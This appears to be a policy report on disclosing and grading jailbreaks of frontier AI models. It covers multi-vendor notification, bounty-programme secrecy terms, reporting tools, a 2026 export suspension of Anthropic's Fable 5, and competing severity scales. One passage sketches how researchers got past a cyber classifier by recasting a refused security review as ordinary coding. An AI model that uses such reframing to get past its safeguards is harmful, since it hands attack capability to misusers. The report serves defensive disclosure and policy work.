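| Grok (X) | 8 April | 17 | yes | yes | none |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | no entry | – | yes | yes | no entry |

The notice periods were uneven, and X got only 17 days. That could be enough time for a classifier update, since Anthropic announced its response to Amazon's technique within 18 days of the export order. Microsoft has no entry. CERT/CC may have considered OpenAI the company to notify, since Copilot relied heavily on OpenAI's models, but Microsoft has its own filters and could have acted separately.

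DeepSeek's statement is the only one on record, and it conflicts with the rest of the note. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek among the services that both jailbreaks affect, but the company's entry gives its status as "Not Affected" for the first jailbreak and "Unknown" for the second. In the statement, DeepSeek said that the model had made up the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example, so no real information had leaked. It called the technique "a traditional jailbreak attack" and denied that it was an architectural vulnerability.

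So DeepSeek accepted that someone had jailbroken its model. It most likely answered "Not Affected" because it read the question as being about security vulnerabilities and did not count a jailbreak as one. A coordinator can compare companies' answers only if the companies agree on what they are reporting, and in this case they evidently didn't.

CERT/CC also wrote in the note that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the entries for individual companies don't support this. DeepSeek promised only to keep improving its protections in general, and the other six companies with an entry have the status "Unknown" and no statement. Some of the companies may have replied privately or fixed the problem without telling CERT/CC. A bank that used one of these models could not have learned from the note whether its supplier had acted.

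Still, the coordinator got the same finding to at least seven companies, including direct competitors, and then published an account without the full prompts. This shows that notifying many developers is feasible. It is much weaker evidence that notification gets jailbreaks fixed, because the record contains no repair dates or retest results. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, so the companies may also have felt little urgency, and a more dangerous jailbreak might have drawn more replies.

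### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

In their essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that most developers have no suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes, which cover ordinary security problems such as access to another user's account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave credit only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

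| Developer and subject | Route for a jailbreak | Terms or experience |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | bounty programme | confidentiality agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic, biological threats | bounty of up to $35,000 | confidentiality agreement, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity on Fable 5 | open programme, unpaid | no confidentiality agreement, but timing to be agreed |
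| Google | feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | no place to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI | email address | automated reply only, in one test |

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper tested SpaceXAI with a real report, emailing the company a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply. One unanswered email can't show how the company handles reports in general. SpaceXAI may have used the report, since Grok later became much more resistant to some jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper had no way to know.

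Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can now block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as in the *Rapid Response* experiments. Both are partly right, since updating a classifier is quick and retraining a model is slow. But even when repairs are slow, Google would still need reports of which techniques work in order to decide what to repair. A thumbs-down on one bad answer doesn't include a description of the method behind it, which can produce thousands more.

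In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered anyone a form for reporting universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats. The company's general disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, also gave an email address for jailbreaks. The essay is therefore too harsh on Anthropic when it says that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. However, Anthropic promised little in return through either channel. The policy commits it to acknowledge reports of ordinary security flaws within three business days, but jailbreaks fall outside the policy's main scope.

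Even well-connected researchers can struggle to get developers to act on their reports. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and has personal contacts at others. The essay says that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee any action. FAR.AI does this kind of testing professionally, so it has an interest in better reporting channels, and outsiders can't check its private exchanges with developers. Longpre and colleagues offer some independent support, since many of the AI researchers they consulted did not know about the channels that OpenAI and Anthropic already had.

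Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that developers fear lawsuits. If a developer records a warning and someone later gets hurt, the record could help a plaintiff prove negligence, so the developer may prefer not to acknowledge the warning. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, though OpenAI later retreated. This makes the explanation plausible, but developers with overloaded inboxes would also fail to respond.

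### Confidentiality agreements

The bounty programmes pay researchers for jailbreaks and require secrecy in return. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets out the terms as of May 2026. Accepted applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They then get free access to a test version of the latest model with its classifiers, and a set of harmful biological questions to try to make it answer. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. The programme covers only biological threats, so it is narrower than the essay implies.

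Participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, even one Anthropic has already fixed, without Anthropic's express consent. OpenAI's terms, as the essay quotes them, cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

If a participant in Anthropic's programme reports a Claude jailbreak and then discovers that it also works on a GPT model, their position is legally ambiguous, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. On a plain reading of Anthropic's terms, OpenAI is outside the programme, so the participant would need Anthropic's consent before warning it. Anthropic may well agree, but the terms set no deadline for an answer and do not mention this case. Anthropic could warn OpenAI even when the participant could not, because the terms let it share or publish submissions for safety research and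 related purposes.

Anthropic has long taken almost the opposite approach to ordinary security flaws. Its disclosure policy asks researchers to report a flaw separately to every AI company it affects, and promises never to restrict such reports. Anthropic repeated this in a separate disclosure programme, which stopped accepting new reports in May 2026, when Anthropic moved them to its bug bounty. Someone who found a badly configured server therefore had a clear right to warn other companies about the same mistake, unlike a participant in the biology programme who found a universal jailbreak.

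There are good reasons for some secrecy. If a participant published a jailbreak before the repair, others could copy it within minutes. The test questions could point attackers towards dangerous topics, and details of how the classifiers work would help people evade them. Secrecy can make sense even after a repair, because the same jailbreak, perhaps with small changes, may still work on another company's model.

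However, that last reason is also the best argument for letting the participant tell the other company. A rule could keep the prompt from the public and still allow private reports to developers whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this kind of NDA. It would cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers notify governments and other developers. Researchers could also describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. The public seems unlikely to lose anything from this change. Developers would lose some control over their reputations, which the essay suggests may be part of what current agreements protect.

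Strict agreements can also drive people away from the programmes. The essay quotes a forum user who was interested in the subject but thought an NDA was a lot to ask, and reports that many comments on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty were critical. Some complained that if OpenAI rejected a submission, the participant would have no recourse and would still have to keep quiet. These comments come from one forum, so they don't show how many capable testers stay away. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

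Developers also judge the severity of the jailbreak reports they receive, usually by rubrics that outsiders can't see. In its biology programme, for instance, Anthropic decides what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information according to its "sole criteria and discretion". A developer that advertises how well its model resisted outside testers has a reason to understate severity. If two developers grade the same jailbreak differently, one may fix it immediately while the other leaves it for months.

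### The technique that Pliny withheld

People who find a jailbreak can also announce that it exists without publishing it. In July 2026, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator did this with a technique said to work on all the leading models.

Withholding the technique prevented the immediate copying that would have followed a post on X. But it also kept outsiders from checking the claim, and a developer can't fix a weakness from an announcement alone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two of the four models withstood FAR.AI's tests later that month. This doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because those tests recombined known techniques and Pliny's could have been new. The claim is plausible, since the UK institute's testers did break GPT-5.6.

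It remains unclear whether Pliny gave the details to any developer, or whether anyone has blocked the technique. A coordinator could at least have told the public which companies knew about it and since when. As things stand, a deployer cannot tell whether such a jailbreak has been fixed, was exaggerated or still works.

### Sharing between developers

One company can pass a report on to others so that the researcher doesn't have to contact them all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement for this purpose. All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have joined it, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the forum's executive director's testimony to a US House subcommittee in June. The agreement is voluntary and covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models.

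Five of the eight companies whose services appear in the CERT/CC note belong to the forum. DeepSeek, Mistral and the developer of Grok do not, so a report shared only among members would not have reached them.

How much the forum's members share is not public. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. But the forum's channel is private, so an outside survey would miss any sharing there. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the forum to publish how much its members use the channel. Even a yearly count of shared jailbreaks and the average time to fix them would help, without revealing any prompts.

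Members compete with each other, so a company that knows of a rival's weakness may gain from saying nothing. Antitrust and export control rules may also discourage sharing, and Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what they allow companies to tell each other. Antitrust law is meant to stop rivals from colluding, so a cautious lawyer might object to regular private exchanges between them, even about safety.

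Anthropic has gone further in cybersecurity. After Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without an NDA, researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they are explicitly allowed to report the same jailbreak to other developers. The programme doesn't pay researchers. It resembles ordinary coordinated disclosure, except that the researcher still has to contact each company and no independent coordinator sets the deadline.

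The essay attributes the contrast with the biology programme to outside pressure, because the US government had just forced Fable 5 out of service over its cyber capabilities. The timing fits, but stricter rules for biology could also be justified because defences against biological weapons take much longer to prepare than defences against cyberattacks. That supports more care with biological details in public, but only weakly supports stopping a researcher from warning another developer in private. It isn't clear how many researchers have used the open programme.

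FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to reach every affected developer with a single report. It grew out of work presented in March 2025 in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), in which 34 authors called for shared reporting standards and better protection for outside researchers. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the tool on 1 July 2026 and estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more of filling in forms.

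The forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Only two forms, from CERT/CC and Google, included a question about whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to. This may be the most urgent question for a jailbreak, because a public jailbreak needs a stopgap the same day.

A FLARE-AI report starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise it shows only the relevant questions, six of which are compulsory. It then produces a report in a standard format that other software can read, and suggests developers, coordinators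 and databases to send it to. The reporter chooses which of them receive it, or can just download it.

One possible recipient of a jailbreak report is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the report enters VINCE, the system CERT/CC also uses to coordinate the handling of ordinary software flaws. Specialists review it and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the developers, vendors and firms that have built the model into their products. They can also publish a vulnerability note. The researcher would then not have to find out who else has the flaw. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute, who advised the project, said that people who report a flaw usually don't check whether other vendors share it.

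At its launch, FLARE-AI was a working demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations have committed to connecting to it. Longpre and colleagues had tested early versions with security researchers, who filed reports on real flaws they had already found, but had not yet measured whether the tool increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. Neither FLARE-AI nor CERT/CC can compel an AI developer to reply, so a developer could ignore a report from CERT/CC in 2026 as easily as in 2025.

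Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse. It would check researchers' identities, grade their jailbreaks by one standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish how long each model took to fix. Publishing these times would give slow developers a reason to hurry, which the CERT/CC note failed to do. Participating developers would fund the rewards.

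The main danger of a clearinghouse is that someone could steal the jailbreaks it holds. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports it creates. But a clearinghouse would need to keep working jailbreaks long enough to grade them and check the repairs. It could delete each prompt once the hosted models were safe, but a stolen copy would still work on any downloaded model with the same weakness.

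## How severity is judged: the Fable 5 suspension and the scoring scales

A clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks needs a single standard that developers and governments accept. No such standard existed in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one bypass of Fable 5 was. As a result, every customer lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

### From release to shutdown

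Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The company had told the government the planned date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to it in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a source close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test the model and approved its release.

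Amazon's researchers found their bypass within two days. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, in which it has invested at least $13 billion. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models were a worry. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

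Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with no details of the threat. Anthropic left the models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

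### Why an order about foreigners removed the model for everyone

The Commerce Department's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the two models to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). It did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. It was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something.

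The order applied to people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country can legally count as exporting it to that person's home country. If using a model counts as receiving the technology, letting a French engineer in Boston use it is an export to France, unless the engineer is a lawful US resident.

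To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of everyone who sent a request. It had no reliable way to check this in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Guessing would have been risky because the letter warned of criminal and civil penalties.

The problem is even harder when a request comes through a deployer. If the insurer's claims assistant calls Fable 5, Anthropic may see only the insurer's account, and the insurer probably doesn't know its customers' citizenship either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in its guide for affected companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that a company could lose service even if its US staff raised no nationality issue. It also told companies to look for indirect uses of the models, such as internal tools, autonomous agents and products that automatically adopt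 the newest model.

These firms lost Fable 5 without any security failure of their own. They could switch to another Claude model, since the order covered only two, but the guide advised them to check first whether customer commitments, data rules or validation procedures required a new review. An all-or-nothing loss is therefore realistic when a model is suspended in response to a jailbreak, because the suspension stops every deployer on the same evening. It seemed too pessimistic for jailbreaks themselves because an attacker has to exploit each deployer separately.

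### The government's reasons

According to Reuters, which saw a copy, Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that the models would end up in the hands of foreign military intelligence, with China and Russia among the countries named. Most people discussed a different reason for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the order to worries that China could try to copy the model.

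The jailbreak explains the timing of the order better than its scope. The order also covered Mythos 5, even though that model's vetted users already had the cybersecurity classifiers lifted and had nothing to bypass. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that helps explain the wider scope. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked.

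Officials also complained about how Anthropic responded to the warning. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially took the position that "this is not a real issue" (*They screwed us*, 2026). A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (NDTV, *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*).

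People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes one who said the first call contained no details, only the request to take the model down. Nearly everyone who described these conversations did so anonymously, so it is hard to know who is right. The two accounts may be compatible. A company that thinks a bypass is trivial could offer to work on it but decline to withdraw the product within 90 minutes, and an official might reasonably hear that as a refusal.

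The most formal account came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified to a House committee. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on an assessment of the dangers of letting the model spread, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government therefore probably had some technical assessment, but his testimony included no findings from it.

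### Anthropic's case and how well it holds up

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The company argued that recalling models over such findings as a general rule would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

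On 30 June, Anthropic published the results of its own tests. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, down to the small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report.

The fullest outside support comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who had been shown Amazon's report by Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with what Amazon's researchers had written. According to a longer description quoted in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026), the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When Fable 5 refused a plain request for a security review, they presented the job as ordinary programming, then turned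 the output into test scripts by hand, in several steps.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Their request shows that the profession largely shared Anthropic's view of what such tools are for, though the signers may not have seen the report.

Officials gave Fox Business a far more serious account, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. If that were true, tests on a few simple flaws wouldn't show how serious the workaround was. Moussouris's description doesn't support the officials' account, but it covers only Amazon's work, not whatever the other five companies reported.

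Anthropic is the only source for several important facts, including the results from weaker models, the 99% block rate of the retrained classifier, and CAISI's high opinion of the safeguards. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post credits CAISI only with a general judgement of the safeguards.

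Anthropic's results don't fully prove its case, even if they are all correct. Finding easy flaws shows that the technique gets past the safeguards, but not how much it could get out of the model. Suppose Fable 5 can find 100 flaws in a large program and weaker models can find 60 of them. If the researchers test the technique on five of those 60, every model will do equally well, and the test won't show whether the technique could also have produced the other 40. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but this describes only what happened in the tests. Testing the technique on much harder code would have been more informative.

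The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic, which called the episode a borderline case involving routine defensive work but intends Fable 5's classifiers to block exploit development. An exploit that gets past the classifiers is evidence of a gap in them, even if it is harmless.

Evidence that Fable 5 could be broken predated Amazon's finding. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the documentation that Anthropic published with the model. According to that documentation, the UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

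On the public evidence, the bypass Amazon found looks minor, and withdrawing the model from everyone because of it looks disproportionate. The case for keeping a Mythos-class model away from foreign intelligence services is stronger, but it depends little on what Amazon found. In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked questions that would have separated the two issues: whether the capability was unique to one model, whether unrestricted models had it too, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard.

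### How the models came back

By 16 June, talks in Washington had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer has. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that month that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof means the reported demand cannot be met. Before deciding whether to act, a government would need to know how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find and how much harm they can do, which the proof doesn't measure.

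On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the jailbreak concerns. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

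Lutnick's public explanation again concerned foreign access. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post about an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

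Anthropic described only one technical fix, the retrained classifier. The promises probably mattered at least as much, because a classifier aimed at one technique does little to stop a foreign intelligence service from using or copying the model.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in July. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below it.

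An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different attacks |
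| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first axis, capability gain, concerns knowledge of hacking, and the third, ease of weaponisation, concerns skill in prompting a model. A jailbreak that takes a week of careful prompting but then produces expert-level exploits would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

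The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The final level can be higher but never lower. Under the draft, an assessor might raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has already produced a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, no repair is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other known problems. This rule prevents a developer from calculating an embarrassing level and then explaining it away, but not from scoring the axes too low in the first place.

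If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessor stops there and rates it CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A harmless example of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, gets CJS-0.

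Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, the severe flaw in the Log4j software component. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before anyone else knew about it, would have been severe, because no other tool could have done this. A jailbreak that got a model to do exactly the same thing today would provide zero capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw.

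A severity rating therefore needs a date. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so a jailbreak's rating may fall within a year even if the developer never repairs it. Lowering the rating is reasonable if its purpose is to decide what to fix first. But it also gives developers an excuse to delay repairs, since some jailbreaks will be rated unimportant if they wait long enough.

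The severity level can also rise overnight. A technique that one trusted researcher keeps secret can score zero on discoverability, but it gets the full score if it is posted on X from that researcher's account. Developers would have to rescore old reports whenever a technique leaks. Scoring secret techniques lower is also a problem because the person who reports a jailbreak rarely knows whether someone else has found it too. A developer could treat a report as less urgent because the finder handled it responsibly.

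### Scoring Amazon's technique

The dispute over Fable 5 is about the first axis, capability gain. Anthropic says much weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, which would make the capability gain zero and the technique CJS-0. Officials said the technique gave access to the full abilities of Mythos. That would put capability gain near the maximum, and the level could be high even if the technique took some skill to use.

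The scale would have helped by focusing the dispute on what weaker models can do, which a laboratory could test in days. Without it, the two sides could argue for weeks over whether the bypass was "narrow" or a "national security threat". The scale would also have forced them to agree on which tasks to test, since tests on easy code would tend to support Anthropic's conclusion.

The question of who should do the scoring would have remained open. Anthropic ran the tests that produce the zero on its own product, while its model was off the market. Resilient Cyber compares this with letting software vendors run the scoring system for their own flaws, and favors handing the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. The article's author discloses a role in founding OWASP's own scoring project, AIVSS. The objection is still sound, and Anthropic also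 has a representative among the project's founding members.

Officials also couldn't have used the scale alone to decide how the government should respond. A CJS-4 jailbreak might call for an emergency classifier, restricted access for unverified users or a complete shutdown, and the levels don't specify which. CNAS suggests matching the response to the risk, with options ranging from patches to cutting off public access. Even if officials had accepted a CJS-0 rating for Amazon's technique, they could still have restricted exports on the grounds they gave in the letter.

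### A formula that counts vendors

0DIN, which pays bounties for jailbreaks, uses a score that starts from a different idea of severity. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.3 RT + 0.3 FD + 0.25 BV + 0.15 BM)

Each of the four terms runs from 0 to 1.

- RT, for retargetability, is the share of tested subjects on which the technique works. It is zero if the technique can't be adapted to other subjects.
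- FD, for fidelity, is the average quality of the answers out of 100, divided by 100.
- BV is the number of vendors whose models the technique breaks, divided by the number tested. A vendor here is a developer such as OpenAI or Google.
- BM is the number of individual models it breaks, divided by the number tested.

Two techniques that work equally well can receive different scores because one reaches more vendors and models. If both work on half of the subjects (RT = 0.5) and produce answers of 80% quality (FD = 0.8), each gets 10 × (0.15 + 0.24) = 3.9 points from those two terms. If the first breaks eight of ten models, from three of five vendors, it would gain another 10 × (0.15 + 0.12) = 2.7 points, for a total of 6.6. If the second breaks two of the ten models, from one of the five vendors, it would gain 0.8 points, for a total of 4.7.

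0DIN has five standard tests. Four ask for dangerous chemical or biological information, and the fifth asks for the text of the first Harry Potter book. None concerns cybersecurity, so 0DIN couldn't grade Amazon's technique with these standard tests. 0DIN also disregards techniques that work only on models from xAI, Mistral or Cohere, because it considers those models too easy to break.

The formula has no term for what people can already get elsewhere. A jailbreak that made every tested model recite a novel, explain well-known chemistry and answer everything else perfectly would score 10, even if all of it was in a public library. A jailbreak that worked on one model in ten, from one vendor in five, and produced only flawless exploits that no human expert could write would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3), or about 3.7, with RT at zero. The CJS draft would reverse this order, with the first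 at zero and the second probably near the top.

This makes more sense given what each organisation has to decide. 0DIN has to decide which submissions deserve a bounty, and a technique that breaks many companies' models is worth knowing about regardless of what it produces. Anthropic has to decide how quickly to repair its own model.

| What the scale counts | CJS draft | 0DIN | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
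| Harm beyond existing tools | yes | no | yes |
| Range of tasks or subjects | yes | yes | yes |
| Effort needed to use it | yes | no | no |
| How easily people can obtain it | yes | no | yes |
| Whether it survives long agent tasks | no | no | yes |
| Number of vendors and models | no | yes | no |

The last column shows the proposal CNAS published four days before Anthropic's. Its axes are universality, depth (whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also through long tasks), unlocks (how dangerous the answers are) and diffusion (how many people can get hold of the technique). Depth is a useful addition, since some of the UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 kept working through long tasks.

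### Whether reach should count

The CJS draft has no axis for how many vendors or products a jailbreak reaches. Its "breadth" refers to tasks and targets, so a technique that works on every major model can get the same score as one that works only on Fable 5. The listed reasons for raising a level don't include reach either, but the list is open-ended, so an assessor could add it.

There is a decent argument for leaving out of a severity score whether a jailbreak also works on other models. Someone who wants an exploit needs only one model to write it, so the most capable vulnerable model sets the limit on what they can get. If a jailbreak works on Fable 5, being able to use it on six weaker models adds little to the attacker's abilities. A developer deciding whether to respond urgently mainly needs to know about its own model.

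A jailbreak's reach affects how long it stays dangerous, because attackers can move to whichever developer is slowest to fix it. If it works on many products, they can also choose the least protected one.

Without a rule about reach, the draft could even give the wrong score. Capability gain is low when other available models can do the same thing, but the draft doesn't specify whether they must do it without a jailbreak. Suppose one technique unlocks equally dangerous abilities in three developers' models. Each developer could record a capability gain of zero because an attacker can already get the same help from the other two developers' models. Anthropic avoided this mistake in its June statement by stressing that other models found Amazon's flaws "without requiring a bypass". The scale should specify that only models that haven't been jailbroken count towards the baseline.

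It seems better to report reach next to the severity level than to add it to the score. A coordinator who reads "CJS-3, works on models from four of the six developers tested" knows how bad the problem is and roughly how many companies to call. 0DIN combines the two in one score, so a reader who sees 6.6 can't tell whether the technique is dangerous or merely widespread. The score also counts all vendors equally, so a small developer with few customers affects it as much as one with a billion users.

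Someone other than the developer would have to do the count, because the developer may not be allowed to attack its competitors' models. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it and its variants on models across the industry, and share the results within the government. If an agency had done this in June, it could have answered the congressional question about other models within days.

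A jailbreak's severity is harder to judge when many products use the same model. Resilient Cyber argues that breaking a customer service chatbot and breaking an agent with access to live infrastructure are completely different risks, even if the technique is identical. Neither the CJS draft nor 0DIN's formula accounts for this difference. The model's developer usually can't account for it either, because it doesn't know what each deployer has connected to the model.

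Software security had the same problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10 and which Anthropic cites as a model. The base score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet, but many organisations used it alone to set repair deadlines. According to Resilient Cyber, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has now replaced its CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a method that accounts for more of this context. The author expects most firms to skip the extra work of assessing context for jailbreaks, as they did for software flaws.

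A deployer could do a rough version of this in an afternoon by taking the developer's CJS level and checking what its own assistant can read, change or spend. A bank whose assistant has no access to accounts might reasonably ignore a CJS-3, while a firm whose coding agent can alter its live product might want to switch the agent off until the developer releases a fix.

### What the law requires after a jailbreak

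The export order created no general rule, because it was a private letter to one company and the government has since withdrawn it. Lawyers disagree about whether it was valid. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that a user of Fable 5 receives answers, not the model's weights or source code, and that the export bureau itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. The government's best reply is probably that enough answers let a foreign laboratory copy the model's abilities. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but a court may have little reason to decide the question now that the controls are gone.

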